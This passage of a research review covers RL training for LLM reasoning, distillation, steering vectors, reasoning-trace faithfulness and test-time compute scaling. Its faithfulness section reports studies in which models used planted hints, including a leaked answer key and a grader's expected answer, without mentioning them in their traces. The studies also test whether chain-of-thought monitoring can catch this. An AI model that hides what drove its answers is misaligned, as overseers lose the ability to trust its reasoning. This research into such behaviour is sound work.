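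| Training steps | pass@1 on new problems (%) | pass@256 on new problems (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Single-attempt accuracy nearly tripled, but the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell by 5.2 points. On the 2024 AIME, another Qwen2.5-7B model solved 19 of 30 problems after training, while its base model had solved the same 19 and four more. On a set of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and its starting model had already solved 19 of those.

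Many attempts also mean many chances to guess. Someone guessing blindly at an AIME answer 1,024 times would have a 64% chance of hitting the right one at least once. To account for this, Yue and colleagues removed the problems that the base model could sometimes guess without any working, then read the chains behind the rarest remaining successes. The base model had at least one sound chain for five of six problems, and the trained model for four of six. The sample is small, but the programming results support the same conclusion, and a program that passes every test is almost impossible to guess.

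The rest of their case is weaker. They argued that a trained model's solutions are already likely under the base model, but they measured this on only two problems. Coverage also did not always shrink. After short runs with six training algorithms, pass@256 on the new problems ranged from 67.0% to 69.7%, compared with 69.1% for the base model.

### Are the losses real, and what causes them?

Chen Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, argued that two curves crossing on a plot isn't enough evidence that the crossover is real. Estimates at neighbouring values of k come from the same attempts, so a chance difference at one k shows up at many others. Yang required statistical support both for the trained model's lead at small k and for its deficit at large k. Of nine public models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used, only one narrowly met this standard, and none did after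 a correction for testing several models.

Token limits also distort the comparison. At 8,000 tokens, the cap cut off 30.6% of the attempts by one 1.5-billion-parameter starting model but only 12.2% of those by its trained version, DeepScaleR. On the same 1,000 problems, the two models' curves didn't cross at 8,000 tokens. They crossed at 16,000 and 32,000, but the crossing had statistical support only at 32,000. On 1,060 competition problems chosen to avoid overlap with DeepScaleR's training data, DeepScaleR and another 1.5-billion-parameter model fell behind their starting model between about 10 and 60 attempts. Two 7-billion-parameter models showed no clear loss. So trained models can fall behind their starting models when given enough attempts, but Yue and colleagues overstated how general this effect is.

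Rewarding correct answers can make a model lose solutions it could previously find. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) attributes this to training on small groups of attempts. If the model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, a group of eight contains no correct one 92.3% of the time, and the model learns nothing from that group under GRPO. Meanwhile, training on easier problems changes the same parameters and strengthens the model's preference for its usual approach, so the rare solution can disappear before training ever rewards it. Zhou trained the model to stay close to its original behaviour on problems where eight attempts by the base model had all failed. In three runs, this gave better results than ordinary GRPO, both with a single attempt per problem and with many.

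Chen Yang's data show more uneven results. Many of the problems that the starting models had solved only once in 128 or 256 attempts became two to seven times easier. Performance fell on the 2% to 3% of problems where the trained model settled on one wrong answer and repeated it. On each of two AIME problems, the starting model had succeeded in 14 of 128 attempts. The trained model, ProRL, solved one of them in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none. Giving the model up to 4,096 tokens of a correct solution to start from recovered fewer than half of these lost problems.

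Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds, is a poor test of whether a model has learned something new. A model that solves a problem about one time in eight is practically certain to solve it at least once in 256 attempts. Further training on such a problem cannot raise pass@256, but it still narrows the range of what the model writes. Most training goes to problems of this kind. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained for 20 epochs, the share of training problems it solved in at least seven of eight attempts rose from 16.0% to 64.3%. Between the fifth epoch and the last, pass@1 on two hard benchmarks went from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Stopping after the fifth epoch would have kept nearly all the gain in pass@1 and avoided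 the loss in pass@256.

### Can longer or harder training reach new problems?

Chen and colleagues also found that some problems the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training, though a larger number went from solvable to unsolved. Some of these gains must be luck, because a problem that a model solves once in 1,000 attempts has a 77% chance of going unsolved in 256. Their other experiment is stronger evidence. When they updated the model only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. GRPO would score all eight failed attempts as zero, but Chen and colleagues use rewards of +1 and −1, so presumably the model could still learn to move away from what had failed.

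Another way to train a model on problems it always fails is to give credit for partial progress. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes families of tasks that the starting model never solved. Training first rewarded partial success and later only complete success, and the model went abruptly from failure to mastery. It could then apply the new strategy to variations and combinations of the tasks, but it kept failing when a task called for a different kind of solution. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) starts from the same difficulty, which is that ordinary training has nothing to reward on the problems that most need new reasoning. These results disprove the claim that reinforcement learning can never teach a model something it couldn't do. They don't show that this often happens when the reward is all or nothing, as it is in most training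 on contest mathematics.

Some researchers proposed longer training as an answer to Yue and colleagues, but it has done less well. ProRL's developers reported that prolonged training enlarged the set of problems a model could solve. But in Chen Yang's test, ProRL was one of the two small models that fell behind their starting model, somewhere between 12 and 63 attempts. Shan Yang tested its successor, ProRL v2, at the length cap used in its training and found that its entire gain in physics came from finishing within that cap.

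That analysis divides each gain in pass@1 into three parts. Finishing is the gain from giving an answer before the tokens run out, and reliability is the gain from being right more often among finished attempts. Reach is the gain on problems that the starting model finished and got wrong in all eight attempts, minus the corresponding loss on problems that the trained model always gets wrong. For 16 of the 20 models, the starting model already finished at least 93% of its attempts under the training cap. On physics problems, these 16 gained an average of 3.2 points from reliability and 0.2 from finishing, while the other four, which often ran out of tokens, gained an average of 7.8 points from finishing and 0.2 from reliability.

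Reach added at most 2.1 points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Yang also rechecked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, by taking more samples or reading the solutions, and confirmed only 3.5% of these gains. All 20 models came from starting models that already wrote long reasoning, though, so the study doesn't show how much a true base model would gain. The developers had also trained the models mainly on a subject other than physics.

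Much of the disagreement over whether training gives models new abilities depends on what counts as an ability. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), describes the emerging view that training mostly sharpens what a model can already do but may unlock new behaviour near the edge of its competence. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites evidence that training can teach models to combine skills from pretraining, though it remains unclear whether they can learn entirely new ones. Even without new skills, combining old ones in a new way can let a model solve problems it couldn't solve before.

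A method that succeeds once in 100 attempts is of little use to someone who can't tell which attempt is right, and it is far from systematic reasoning. Raising the success rate from 1% to 80% is a large step toward systematic reasoning, whether or not the base model could have found the solution by chance. The evidence also comes from models of at most 32 billion parameters, trained with far less computation than the leading laboratories use, so it may not hold for the models that win olympiad medals.

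### Learning from another model's traces

Distillation trains a model by imitation instead of trial and error. A stronger model, the teacher, writes solutions, and developers fine-tune a weaker one, the student, to predict them token by token. DeepSeek released several small models trained this way on R1's traces. Yue and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter one beat its base model at every number of attempts they tested, which models trained with reinforcement learning had not done. In Chen Yang's controlled runs, four models trained with GRPO fell behind their base model at around 200 attempts and stayed behind up to 4,096, but one trained by supervised fine-tuning stayed ahead throughout.

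The student model may not need many training examples. LIMO ("Less Is More for Reasoning"), published in 2025 by Yixin Ye and colleagues, greatly improved a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's results on competition mathematics by fine-tuning it on just 817 hand-picked problems with long, carefully organised solutions. A similar model, s1, used 1,000. Ye and colleagues argued that a model with enough mathematics in its pretraining already has the knowledge and needs only a few good demonstrations of how to use it at length. Their result is therefore hard to transfer to a model with weaker pretraining.

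Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, tested which features of the traces matter. They had a small Qwen3 model write 16 solutions to each of 3,000 mathematics problems, separated the 22,222 that ended in a correct answer from the 25,778 that did not, and fine-tuned separate models on each set. On mathematics benchmarks, the models trained on wrong solutions reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on correct ones, and 94.7% of their improvement over the base model. The two groups also did about equally well on tests of science, general knowledge and programming.

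After Qwen3-4B-Base was trained on wrong solutions, its accuracy on the same problems rose by 21.5 points, almost as much as the 23.3 points it gained from correct solutions, so it did not simply memorise the mistakes. This doesn't mean that bad reasoning trains a model as well as good reasoning does. A single slip in otherwise sensible working can lead to a wrong final answer, so the "wrong" solutions may still be mostly right.

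The variety of problems also mattered little. When the researchers kept the total number of sampled solutions about constant, students trained on 500 problems with 128 samples each did about as well as students trained on 16,000 problems with 4 samples each. In another test, the researchers trained each student only on problems it could already solve in at least seven of eight attempts. This left 444 problems for an 8-billion-parameter model and 643 for a 14-billion-parameter one, and both models still improved on other benchmarks. Yu and colleagues conclude that distillation mainly teaches a way of working, such as breaking a problem into parts and keeping a long derivation going, rather than facts.

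A new habit can widen a model's coverage without adding knowledge, so this need not conflict with Yue and colleagues, who took the distilled model's better coverage as evidence of new reasoning patterns. If a base model almost never writes a long, orderly derivation, it won't solve the problems that need one, even in 1,000 attempts.

### Passing on the ability to write proofs

Olympiad proofs can require very long reasoning traces, which a small model may not have the room to imitate. *SimpleOPD* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2026) instead uses on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own attempts and the teacher scores them. Each token's score is the natural logarithm of the teacher's probability for that token minus the natural logarithm of the student's. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5, the score is +0.59 when the teacher's probability is 0.9 and −1.61 when it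 is 0.1. The student therefore gets feedback on every token, whereas reinforcement learning on final answers gives a single score for thousands of tokens.

The teacher was SU-01, a 30-billion-parameter model that performs at gold-medal level on olympiad problems and can reason for more than 100,000 tokens. Some students came from other model families, which split text into tokens differently, so the researchers used the teacher's score only where both models had a token covering the same characters. They trained the students on 4,528 proof problems. One student, Intern-S2-Preview, improved from 34.0 to 55.2 on ProofBench, a set of olympiad proof problems, as graded by another AI model. It also improved on science tests, though all the training problems were mathematical.

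At first, the method made the students' traces grow out of control. The teacher's own traces were far longer, so it tended to give a low probability to stopping where the students stopped, and training discouraged them from stopping. Attempts increasingly hit the length limit, and one student gave the correct answer to an AIME problem and then repeated the same check 972 times. The researchers stopped scoring the markers that end the reasoning and the response, which helped but did not solve the problem. Adding a penalty for drifting too far from the student's original behaviour cut the share of truncated attempts to nearly zero, and accuracy kept improving.

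## What a long reasoning trace contains

The long traces that this training produces include false starts, doubts and repeated checks. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, collected 20 traces from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1. The traces averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens. They used GPT-4o to label every sentence by its function, and they printed most of one trace.

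### One trace, sentence by sentence

The problem asks how many digits the base-16 number 66666 has when written in base 2. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, or bits, so the five digits give 20 bits. The first 6 is 0110, and dropping its leading zero leaves 19. The table summarises the first 74 sentences, numbered from 0.

| Sentences | What the model writes | Function |
|---|---|---|
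| 0 | The question in its own words | Restating the problem |
| 2–3 | One base-16 digit is four bits, so count the digits and multiply | Recall and planning |
| 5–8 | Five digits, so 5 × 4 = 20 | First attempt |
| 9–11 | Is that always so? Yes, so 20 | A check that misses the error |
| 12 | It should convert the number, or look for a leading zero | Doubt |
| 13–14 | Perhaps find the decimal value and count the bits of that | Change of approach |
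| 15–33 | The decimal value is 419,430 | Calculation |
| 34–41 | This lies between 2¹⁸ and 2¹⁹, so 19 bits | Calculation |
| 42–45 | 19 does not match the earlier 20 | Noticing an error |
| 46–63 | The same conversion again, with the same result | Checking |
| 64–73 | Leading zeros might explain the gap, then more doubt, then leading zeros again | Explaining the error |

The model recovers in sentence 13 by trying a different method. The long recheck in sentences 46 to 63 repeats the same multiplications in the same order, so it could catch an arithmetic slip but not a flaw in the method. The model never gives the short argument, 3 + 4 × 4 = 19, in these sentences, although it mentions leading zeros as early as sentence 12.

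Across the 20 traces, 32.7% of sentences were calculation, 20.1% recalled facts, 15.5% were planning, and 14.0% expressed doubt or changed approach. The labels are rough. For example, GPT-4o labelled sentence 66 as planning, although it is where the model first suggests that leading zeros explain the gap.

### Which sentences decide the answer

Bogdan and colleagues tested which sentences the model needed by cutting a trace off just before a given sentence and having the model write the rest 100 times. They did the same with the sentence left in, then compared the two sets of final answers. They ignored continuations that began with a sentence close in meaning to the original, since these can't show what happens without it. They used ten problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, with one correct and one incorrect trace for each.

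In the base-16 example, the expected accuracy falls from sentence 6 to sentence 12 as the model settles on 20, then jumps at sentence 13, where the model proposes converting to decimal. The paper lists five other sentences the model wrote at that point in new attempts. Two led to the right answer, including one that also proposed converting to decimal. Three led to a wrong answer, including one that began by noting that 6 is 0110 in binary, the fact that explains the correct answer.

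Across all the traces, planning sentences and expressions of doubt changed the final answer more than calculations or recalled facts did. A second distilled model, based on Llama, showed the same pattern. An older method, which stops the model after each sentence and forces it to answer, gives the opposite ranking, with calculations first. That method misses the value of a plan because a plan helps only after the model has carried it out. Calculations matter less under resampling because the plan usually determines them. Once the model has decided to convert the number, almost any continuation will include 6 × 65,536 = 393,216.

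The researchers also blocked attention to one sentence at a time and measured how the predictions for later sentences changed. This linked the doubt in sentence 12 to the conflicting result in sentence 43 and the explanation in sentence 66. The measure agreed with the resampling results in 19 of the 20 traces, but only weakly, with an average correlation of 0.20. The researchers also found attention heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences, mostly plans, doubts and checks. Disabling 512 of these heads, out of the model's 1,920, cut its accuracy on 32 problems from 64.1% to 27.7%. Disabling 512 other heads from the same layers cut it to 37.3%.

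### The habits that help a model learn

*Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) compared five distilled reasoning models with five ordinary ones on 100 tasks, including riddles and probability questions. The reasoning models wrote 27.6 sentences on average and the ordinary ones 14.4. A larger share of the reasoning models' sentences expressed doubt, changed approach or tried out an example, while the share spent on deduction was similar. These counts don't show whether those habits cause the reasoning models' better results.

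Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, tested this with experiments on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. They counted four behaviours:

- verification, which means checking a result
- backtracking, which means dropping an approach that is failing
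- subgoal setting, which means aiming for an intermediate result first
- backward chaining, which means working back from the target

Two base models with 3 billion parameters each, one from the Qwen family and one from the Llama family, went through the same 250 steps of reinforcement learning. Both started with low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%. Qwen had shown more of all four behaviours before training, which probably mattered because reinforcement learning can only strengthen what already appears in successful attempts.

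To test that explanation, the researchers first fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to show chosen behaviours. When the examples included backtracking, Llama then improved about as much as Qwen. When the chains of thought were empty, or were filler as long as the real ones, it stayed at 30% to 35%, so extra length alone didn't help. Examples with the right behaviours but wrong answers worked as well as correct ones, which fits what Yu and colleagues found for distillation.

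A model can also learn these behaviours from ordinary text. The researchers selected mathematical web pages that contained them, had a model rewrite the pages as questions with worked thoughts and answers, and trained Llama on 8.3 million tokens of the rewritten text. Llama then matched Qwen. A control set of the same size, made from pages with few such behaviours, brought little improvement.

Countdown is a narrow test, though. When Llama started with all four behaviours, training strengthened backtracking and verification and weakened the other two. That makes sense in a game that mostly involves trying combinations, but a proof may depend much more on good subgoals. Qwen also wrote fewer checks late in training. It stopped noting, for example, that 8 × 35 is 280 and too high, and listed attempts until one worked. It was presumably still comparing each result with the target, but a count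 of written checks would miss these unwritten comparisons.

### Switching backtracking on and off

Each layer of a transformer turns a token into a long list of numbers, called activations, which it passes to the next layer. Venhoff and colleagues averaged the activations of distilled models at the points where they were backtracking, and subtracted the average over all the text. The difference is a direction in activation space, called a steering vector. Adding this vector while a model was writing made it backtrack more, and subtracting it made it backtrack less. Vectors for doubt and for testing examples worked in the same way. The researchers tested the vectors on 50 new tasks with three models. They measured how much of the text showed each behaviour, but not whether the answers improved.

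In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether training creates this direction or the base model already has it. They used a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and the version of it distilled from R1. They fed the distilled model's traces to the base model and computed a backtracking vector from the base model's activations alone. The most effective vectors came from 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking started, usually around the beginning of the previous sentence. Adding the base model's vector to the distilled model made it write "wait" and "hmm" far more often, and this worked about as well as adding a vector from the distilled model itself. Neither vector made the base model backtrack.

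So the base model already represented something useful for backtracking, but only the distilled model backtracked in response to it. It is unclear what the direction represents. The direction does not directly make the word "wait" more likely, and it is often present when no backtracking follows, so it can be only part of the mechanism.

In a later paper, *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to turn base models into reasoning models by steering alone. They sorted the sentences in each reasoning model's traces into 5 to 15 categories and, for each category, found a vector that produced the corresponding behaviour in the base model. The base model then wrote the solution. Wherever the reasoning model would have chosen a different next token, the reasoning model's activations determined which category's vector to add.

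With four models trained purely by reinforcement learning, steering only about 5% to 12% of tokens closed about 76% of the accuracy gap between the base and reasoning models, averaged over three sets of mathematics problems. In the largest pair, with 32 billion parameters, the base model scored 69.5% on GSM8K, the steered model 95.5% and the reasoning model 97.2%. On the harder MATH-500, the scores were 61.1%, 81.8% and 95.8%. Choosing the categories at random closed only 20% to 28% of the gap in the two pairs where the researchers tried it, and using random vectors made the models less accurate than no steering.

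These results suggest that the base models could already perform the behaviours, and that reinforcement learning mostly taught them when to do so. But the base model had considerable help, because the reasoning model chose when to steer and in which direction, and the researchers had tuned the vectors to reproduce the reasoning model's next tokens. The results also don't show that a base model could find the ideas an olympiad problem needs.

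For four distilled models, steering closed only 11% of the gap on average. Venhoff and colleagues think distillation teaches new behaviours, but say their method may have failed to find the right vectors. Steering recovered essentially none of the gap for one of the four pairs, the Llama pair that Ward and colleagues had studied. The two results are consistent, because a base model that does not respond to a backtracking vector would gain little from one.

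### Are the written steps the ones the model used?

A trace is faithful if it accurately reports what led the model to its answer. OpenAI's plan to monitor o1 by reading its chain of thought assumes that the traces are faithful. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Yanda Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption by planting hints in multiple-choice questions. In cases where a hint changed the answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1 mentioned it 39% of the time. When reinforcement learning made a model use such hints more, it still mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

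Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a similar test on 12 open models with 498 questions. Each question appeared once without a hint and then with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to that answer, which happened 10,276 times. Using Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, Young found that the trace acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, and the rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Young also used a second method, which searched for telltale phrases and passed unclear cases to a panel of three other models. The table gives the results for the five hints that added text to the question.

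| The hint | Acknowledged, by Claude Sonnet 4 (%) | Acknowledged, by phrase search and panel (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| Data attached to the question lists this answer | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| This answer comes from a key obtained without permission | 79.4 | 88.4 |

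The two methods differ most on the professor hint. The phrase search accepted any trace that mentioned a professor, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the answer depended on the hint. A trace that mentions the professor's view but justifies the same answer on other grounds would pass the phrase search and could fail Claude's test. R1 scored 74.8% with Claude Sonnet 4 as judge, almost twice the figure Chen's group reported, and Young attributes this partly to blunter hints. These percentages evidently depend heavily on the test, so they are a poor guide to how often a model's reasoning goes unstated. But even the more generous method found more than 1,700 cases in which a trace left out an influence that had apparently changed the answer.

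A reasoning trace can omit something without giving a false account. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a trace is always incomplete because it has to compress computation spread across a whole network into a line of text. They tested Llama and Gemma models on multi-step questions. In some models, other measures of faithfulness accepted more than half of the traces that the hint test had rejected. Their argument is a fair defence of a trace that omits a minor influence, but it is less convincing when the omitted hint is the reason the model changed its answer.

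*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, argues that a model can take in a hint such as "the answer is A" in a single pass through its layers, so it doesn't need to write about it. If the hint takes more steps to work out than a single pass allows, the model has to write them down.

METR tested whether traces reveal the use of clues by giving models mathematics problems they had failed in all ten attempts, along with clues that ranged from trivial to complicated. One clue gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. Among 21,272 attempts with clues that the models could not work out without a chain of thought, METR found only three in which the trace plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue. A separate model that saw the problem and the solver's output, but not the clue, correctly identified 99.3%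 of the attempts that had used a clue and 96.2% of those that had not.

METR had to use an unusual prompt to make the models rely on the clues, and that prompt may also have made them more open about doing so. METR also deliberately used a loose definition of faithfulness. For example, the clue might be 7 + 8 × 2, and the model might write that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, then add 7 and answer 23. METR counts this as faithful because the trace shows all the working, even though the model invented its reason for doing it. Under a strict definition, which requires the model to say that it used the clue, the traces were unreliable even for complicated clues.

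### Reading a neat trace

On a hard contest problem, the calculations and case checks in a trace are probably part of how the model reaches its answer. The sharp drop in Qwen3-32B's accuracy when researchers replaced its chains with filler also supports this. The trace is a much weaker guide to anything the model can do in one pass. If a model remembers the answer to a published problem, the memory works like one of METR's trivial clues. The model could write a plausible derivation towards that answer without mentioning that it already had it.

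Final answers contain even less evidence of the hints than traces do. Young searched both for words connected with the hints and found them in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and 0%. Young interprets this as models suppressing what they had recognised, but a short answer may leave out the hint because it leaves out most of the trace. Either way, someone who sees only the final answer will usually not learn that a hint played a part.

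Visible checks also don't show that a solution is right. Another problem in the *Thought Anchors* set asks how many more 4s than 8s a printer needs for the page numbers of a 488-page book. In one trace, the model counts 48 pages ending in 4, when there are 49, and so gets a difference of 89 instead of 90. It then writes "Wait, that seems quite a large difference" and says it will go through each step again. It later rechecks the hundreds place, which was already correct, but the trace still ends in a wrong answer.

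People nevertheless treat traces as explanations in fields where mistakes are serious. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) found that 16 of 42 chain-of-thought papers on medical AI and 17 of 27 on autonomous systems presented the reasoning as a way of making a model interpretable. A doctor can check whether the medical argument in a trace is sound, but can't tell from the trace alone whether something it doesn't mention, such as a colleague's opinion in the patient's notes, decided the diagnosis. Testing that requires removing the opinion and running the model again.

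## Thinking longer, trying again and choosing an answer

Developers and users can use more test-time compute on a question in three ways. The model can write one longer trace or many independent ones. Many traces require a way to choose among their answers, which can also use compute. OpenAI's tests of o1 on the 2024 AIME involved all three.

| Model | Attempts per problem | Method of choosing | Accuracy (%) |
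|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1 | none | 12 |
| o1 | 1 | none | 74 |
| o1 | 64 | majority vote | 83 |
| o1 | 1,000 | re-ranking by a learned scoring function | 93 |

With its long traces, o1 scored 62 points higher than GPT-4o did with short answers, although the two models differ in more than the length of what they write. Voting among 64 attempts raised o1's score another 9 points, to 83%. It reached 93% when a trained scoring function rated 1,000 attempts, but OpenAI did not describe how that function worked. Because the number of attempts and the method of choosing changed together, it is unclear which of them produced the last gain.

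OpenAI's plot showed o1's single-attempt accuracy rising smoothly with test-time compute, but the compute axis was logarithmic, so each further gain required multiplying the compute.

### Voting and re-ranking

Majority voting works when a model's wrong answers are scattered. Suppose a model solves a problem in 30% of its attempts and no single wrong answer appears in more than 10%. Out of 64 attempts, the right answer gets about 19 votes and any other answer gets about 6 at most, so the vote is almost always right. But if 45% of attempts end in the same wrong answer, that answer gets about 29 votes, and adding more attempts makes the vote more likely to pick it.

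o1's results fit this. On the AIME, where an answer can be any whole number up to 999, voting raised its accuracy by 9 points. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, it raised accuracy only from 77.3% to 78.0%, and on the biology questions accuracy fell slightly. With so few options, wrong attempts probably often agree. Voting also did little for GPT-4o on the AIME. OpenAI's appendix, which gives a slightly lower single-attempt score than the table above, has it rising from 9.3% to 13.4%.

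Majority voting doesn't work for proofs, because no two have the same wording. A verifier has to judge each one, and its mistakes matter more when correct attempts are rare. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct attempt and 5% of incorrect ones. If a model is right one time in ten, 1,000 attempts yield about 100 correct ones and 45 incorrect ones that pass, so a random pick among the accepted attempts is right 69% of the time. If the model is right one time in 1,000, there is still a 63% chance that at least one attempt is correct, but the verifier also accepts about 50 incorrect ones, so a random pick is right only about 2% of the time.

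A learned scorer can also perform worse as the number of attempts grows. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, attribute this to always taking the highest score. With more candidates, it is more likely that a flaw in the scorer gives a wrong one a high score. Language models used as judges also tend to favour longer answers, and the order of the candidates can affect their choice.

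Some methods score unfinished traces and continue only the promising ones, which saves tokens but can discard an attempt that would have gone on to reach the right answer.

### Forcing a model to stop or continue

A reasoning model normally ends its trace by generating a marker that closes the reasoning. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) controlled when this marker appeared, a technique they called budget forcing. To shorten a trace, they inserted the marker, and the model gave its best answer so far. To lengthen one, they blocked the marker and added the word "Wait". In one example, the model had counted two r's in "raspberry" and was about to finish. After they added "Wait", it reread the question, counted again and found three.

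They applied this to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that they had fine-tuned on 1,000 questions from a pool of 59,029, for which a Google model had written reasoning traces. Two Qwen models had failed most of the 1,000. The selection covered 50 subject areas and favored long traces. An automatic grader judged 53.6% of the traces correct, but the researchers kept the wrong ones because they wanted the model to learn the process of reasoning. Training took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors.

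The original Qwen model solved 8 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME. The fine-tuned model, s1, solved 15, and budget forcing raised this to 17. Gains flattened by the sixth forced continuation, and forcing too many continuations sent the model into repetitive loops. Two extra problems are weak evidence that "Wait" improves reasoning. When the researchers blocked the end-of-thinking marker only twice, "Wait" gave 16 correct answers, while "Hmm", "Alternatively" or no added word gave 15.

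Muennighoff and colleagues also compared s1 with a majority vote among up to 64 answers from the original Qwen model. The vote never matched s1, which they took as support for longer traces over parallel ones. But only s1 had been trained to reason at length. Running 16 traces of s1 in parallel, with a second model scoring the steps, scaled better than telling s1 to use more steps. With an allowance of 512 steps, s1 exceeded its context window on 12 of the 30 problems.

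### Do long traces cause mistakes?

In another test, Muennighoff and colleagues sampled answers from s1 until one was shorter than a set limit. Accuracy fell as they raised the limit. *Don't Overthink it* (2025) reports the same pattern for several models. Among traces written for the same question, the shortest was right more often than the longest, by up to 34.5 percentage points. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that on several AIME problems, R1's accuracy rose with the length of the trace, peaked and then fell.

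These comparisons don't show that length causes mistakes. Muennighoff and colleagues suggested that short traces tend to come from attempts that were on the right track from the start, while a model that has gone wrong backtracks and writes more. If so, stopping it early would produce a wrong answer sooner. Truncating traces lowered accuracy for the small model that Hu and colleagues tested.

In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) tested whether models reach a correct answer and then abandon it. They cut each reasoning trace after every step and forced the model to answer, working mainly with models that answer questions about images. On one benchmark, the model MM-Eureka got 75.8% right with no reasoning and 76.4% with its full traces. Always stopping at the first point where its answer was correct would have raised its score to 86.0%. So on almost one question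 in ten, the model could produce the right answer partway through but ended with a wrong one.

This overstates how much the models knew. A trace with 20 steps gives 20 chances to produce the right answer, and a model that wavers between two options will pass through the right one by luck. However, the losses were more common on questions with free-form answers (24%), where luck should play a smaller part, than on multiple-choice questions (11%). Caldarella and colleagues also found such losses in text-only models. Models can't stop at the ideal point in practice, since finding it requires knowing the answer. Ordinary early-stopping methods removed up to half of the redundant reasoning but didn't prevent the losses.

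### Tasks on which more thinking hurts

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which accuracy falls as models think longer. Standard arithmetic benchmarks showed no such effect, so they built their own tasks. In the simplest, the model is told that it has an apple and an orange, given up to five irrelevant statements about probabilities or snippets of code, and asked how many fruits it has. The answer is always 2.

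Claude Opus 4 got nearly all of these right without reasoning. When the researchers asked for longer reasoning, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% with the probability statements and to about 80% with the code. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 stayed about the same with the statements and improved with the code. R1's accuracy dropped from 70% to 30% with five distracting statements, but only when the researchers sampled five answers to each question and compared the shortest with the longest. That comparison has the same weakness as the ones above, because an attempt that gets distracted will also run longer. R1 showed no such drop when the researchers set the amount of thinking themselves.

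Familiar wording caused a different kind of mistake. In one question, there is a 50.7% chance that two people in a room of n share a birthday, and the model must work out how many rooms there are. Opus 4 and R1 did worse on such questions as they reasoned longer. In their traces, they often named the paradox that the wording resembled and then tried to apply its solution. o3 did better when extra distractors made the paradox harder to recognise.

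In a third task, the models had to predict students' grades from facts about their lives. Study time was by far the best predictor, but Opus 4 gave more weight to sleep and stress when it thought for longer. Adding a few examples of students with known grades to the prompt largely corrected this.

These tasks include distracting details, which olympiad problems rarely do, so the results don't imply that longer thinking lowers contest scores. They are still relevant to systematic reasoning, because thinking longer made some models more sensitive to wording.

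Thinking for longer also helps little when a question asks for a fact. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), thinking raised GPT-5's accuracy on short factual questions from 20.1% to 41.4%, using fewer than 500 tokens on average, but longer thinking added little. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered more of these questions correctly with thinking, but the share it answered incorrectly also rose, from 29.1% to 48.1%.

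### A limit that training can create

Later work found that the effect of longer thinking depends on the model. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) reports that adding "Wait" to the traces of mid-sized models first raised accuracy and then lowered it, and that spending the same number of tokens on parallel traces with a majority vote worked better. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) responds that such findings come from older models. In its tests, some model families could sustain long, coherent traces, which helped them on hard problems, while others did better with short ones. It attributes the difference to how developers trained the models after pretraining.

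Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026), in *Budget Internalization*, confirmed by experiment that training can have this effect. They used GRPO to train Qwen3.5-4B, a small model that already writes long traces, on competition mathematics, cutting off every training attempt at 8,000 tokens. They then tested it on the 60 problems of the 2024 and 2025 AIME under various token limits.

| Token limit in the test | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 |
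|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training (%) | 0.3 | 9.2 | 34.2 | 65.4 | 78.8 |
| After this training (%) | 22.7 | 50.4 | 56.5 | 56.5 | 56.5 |

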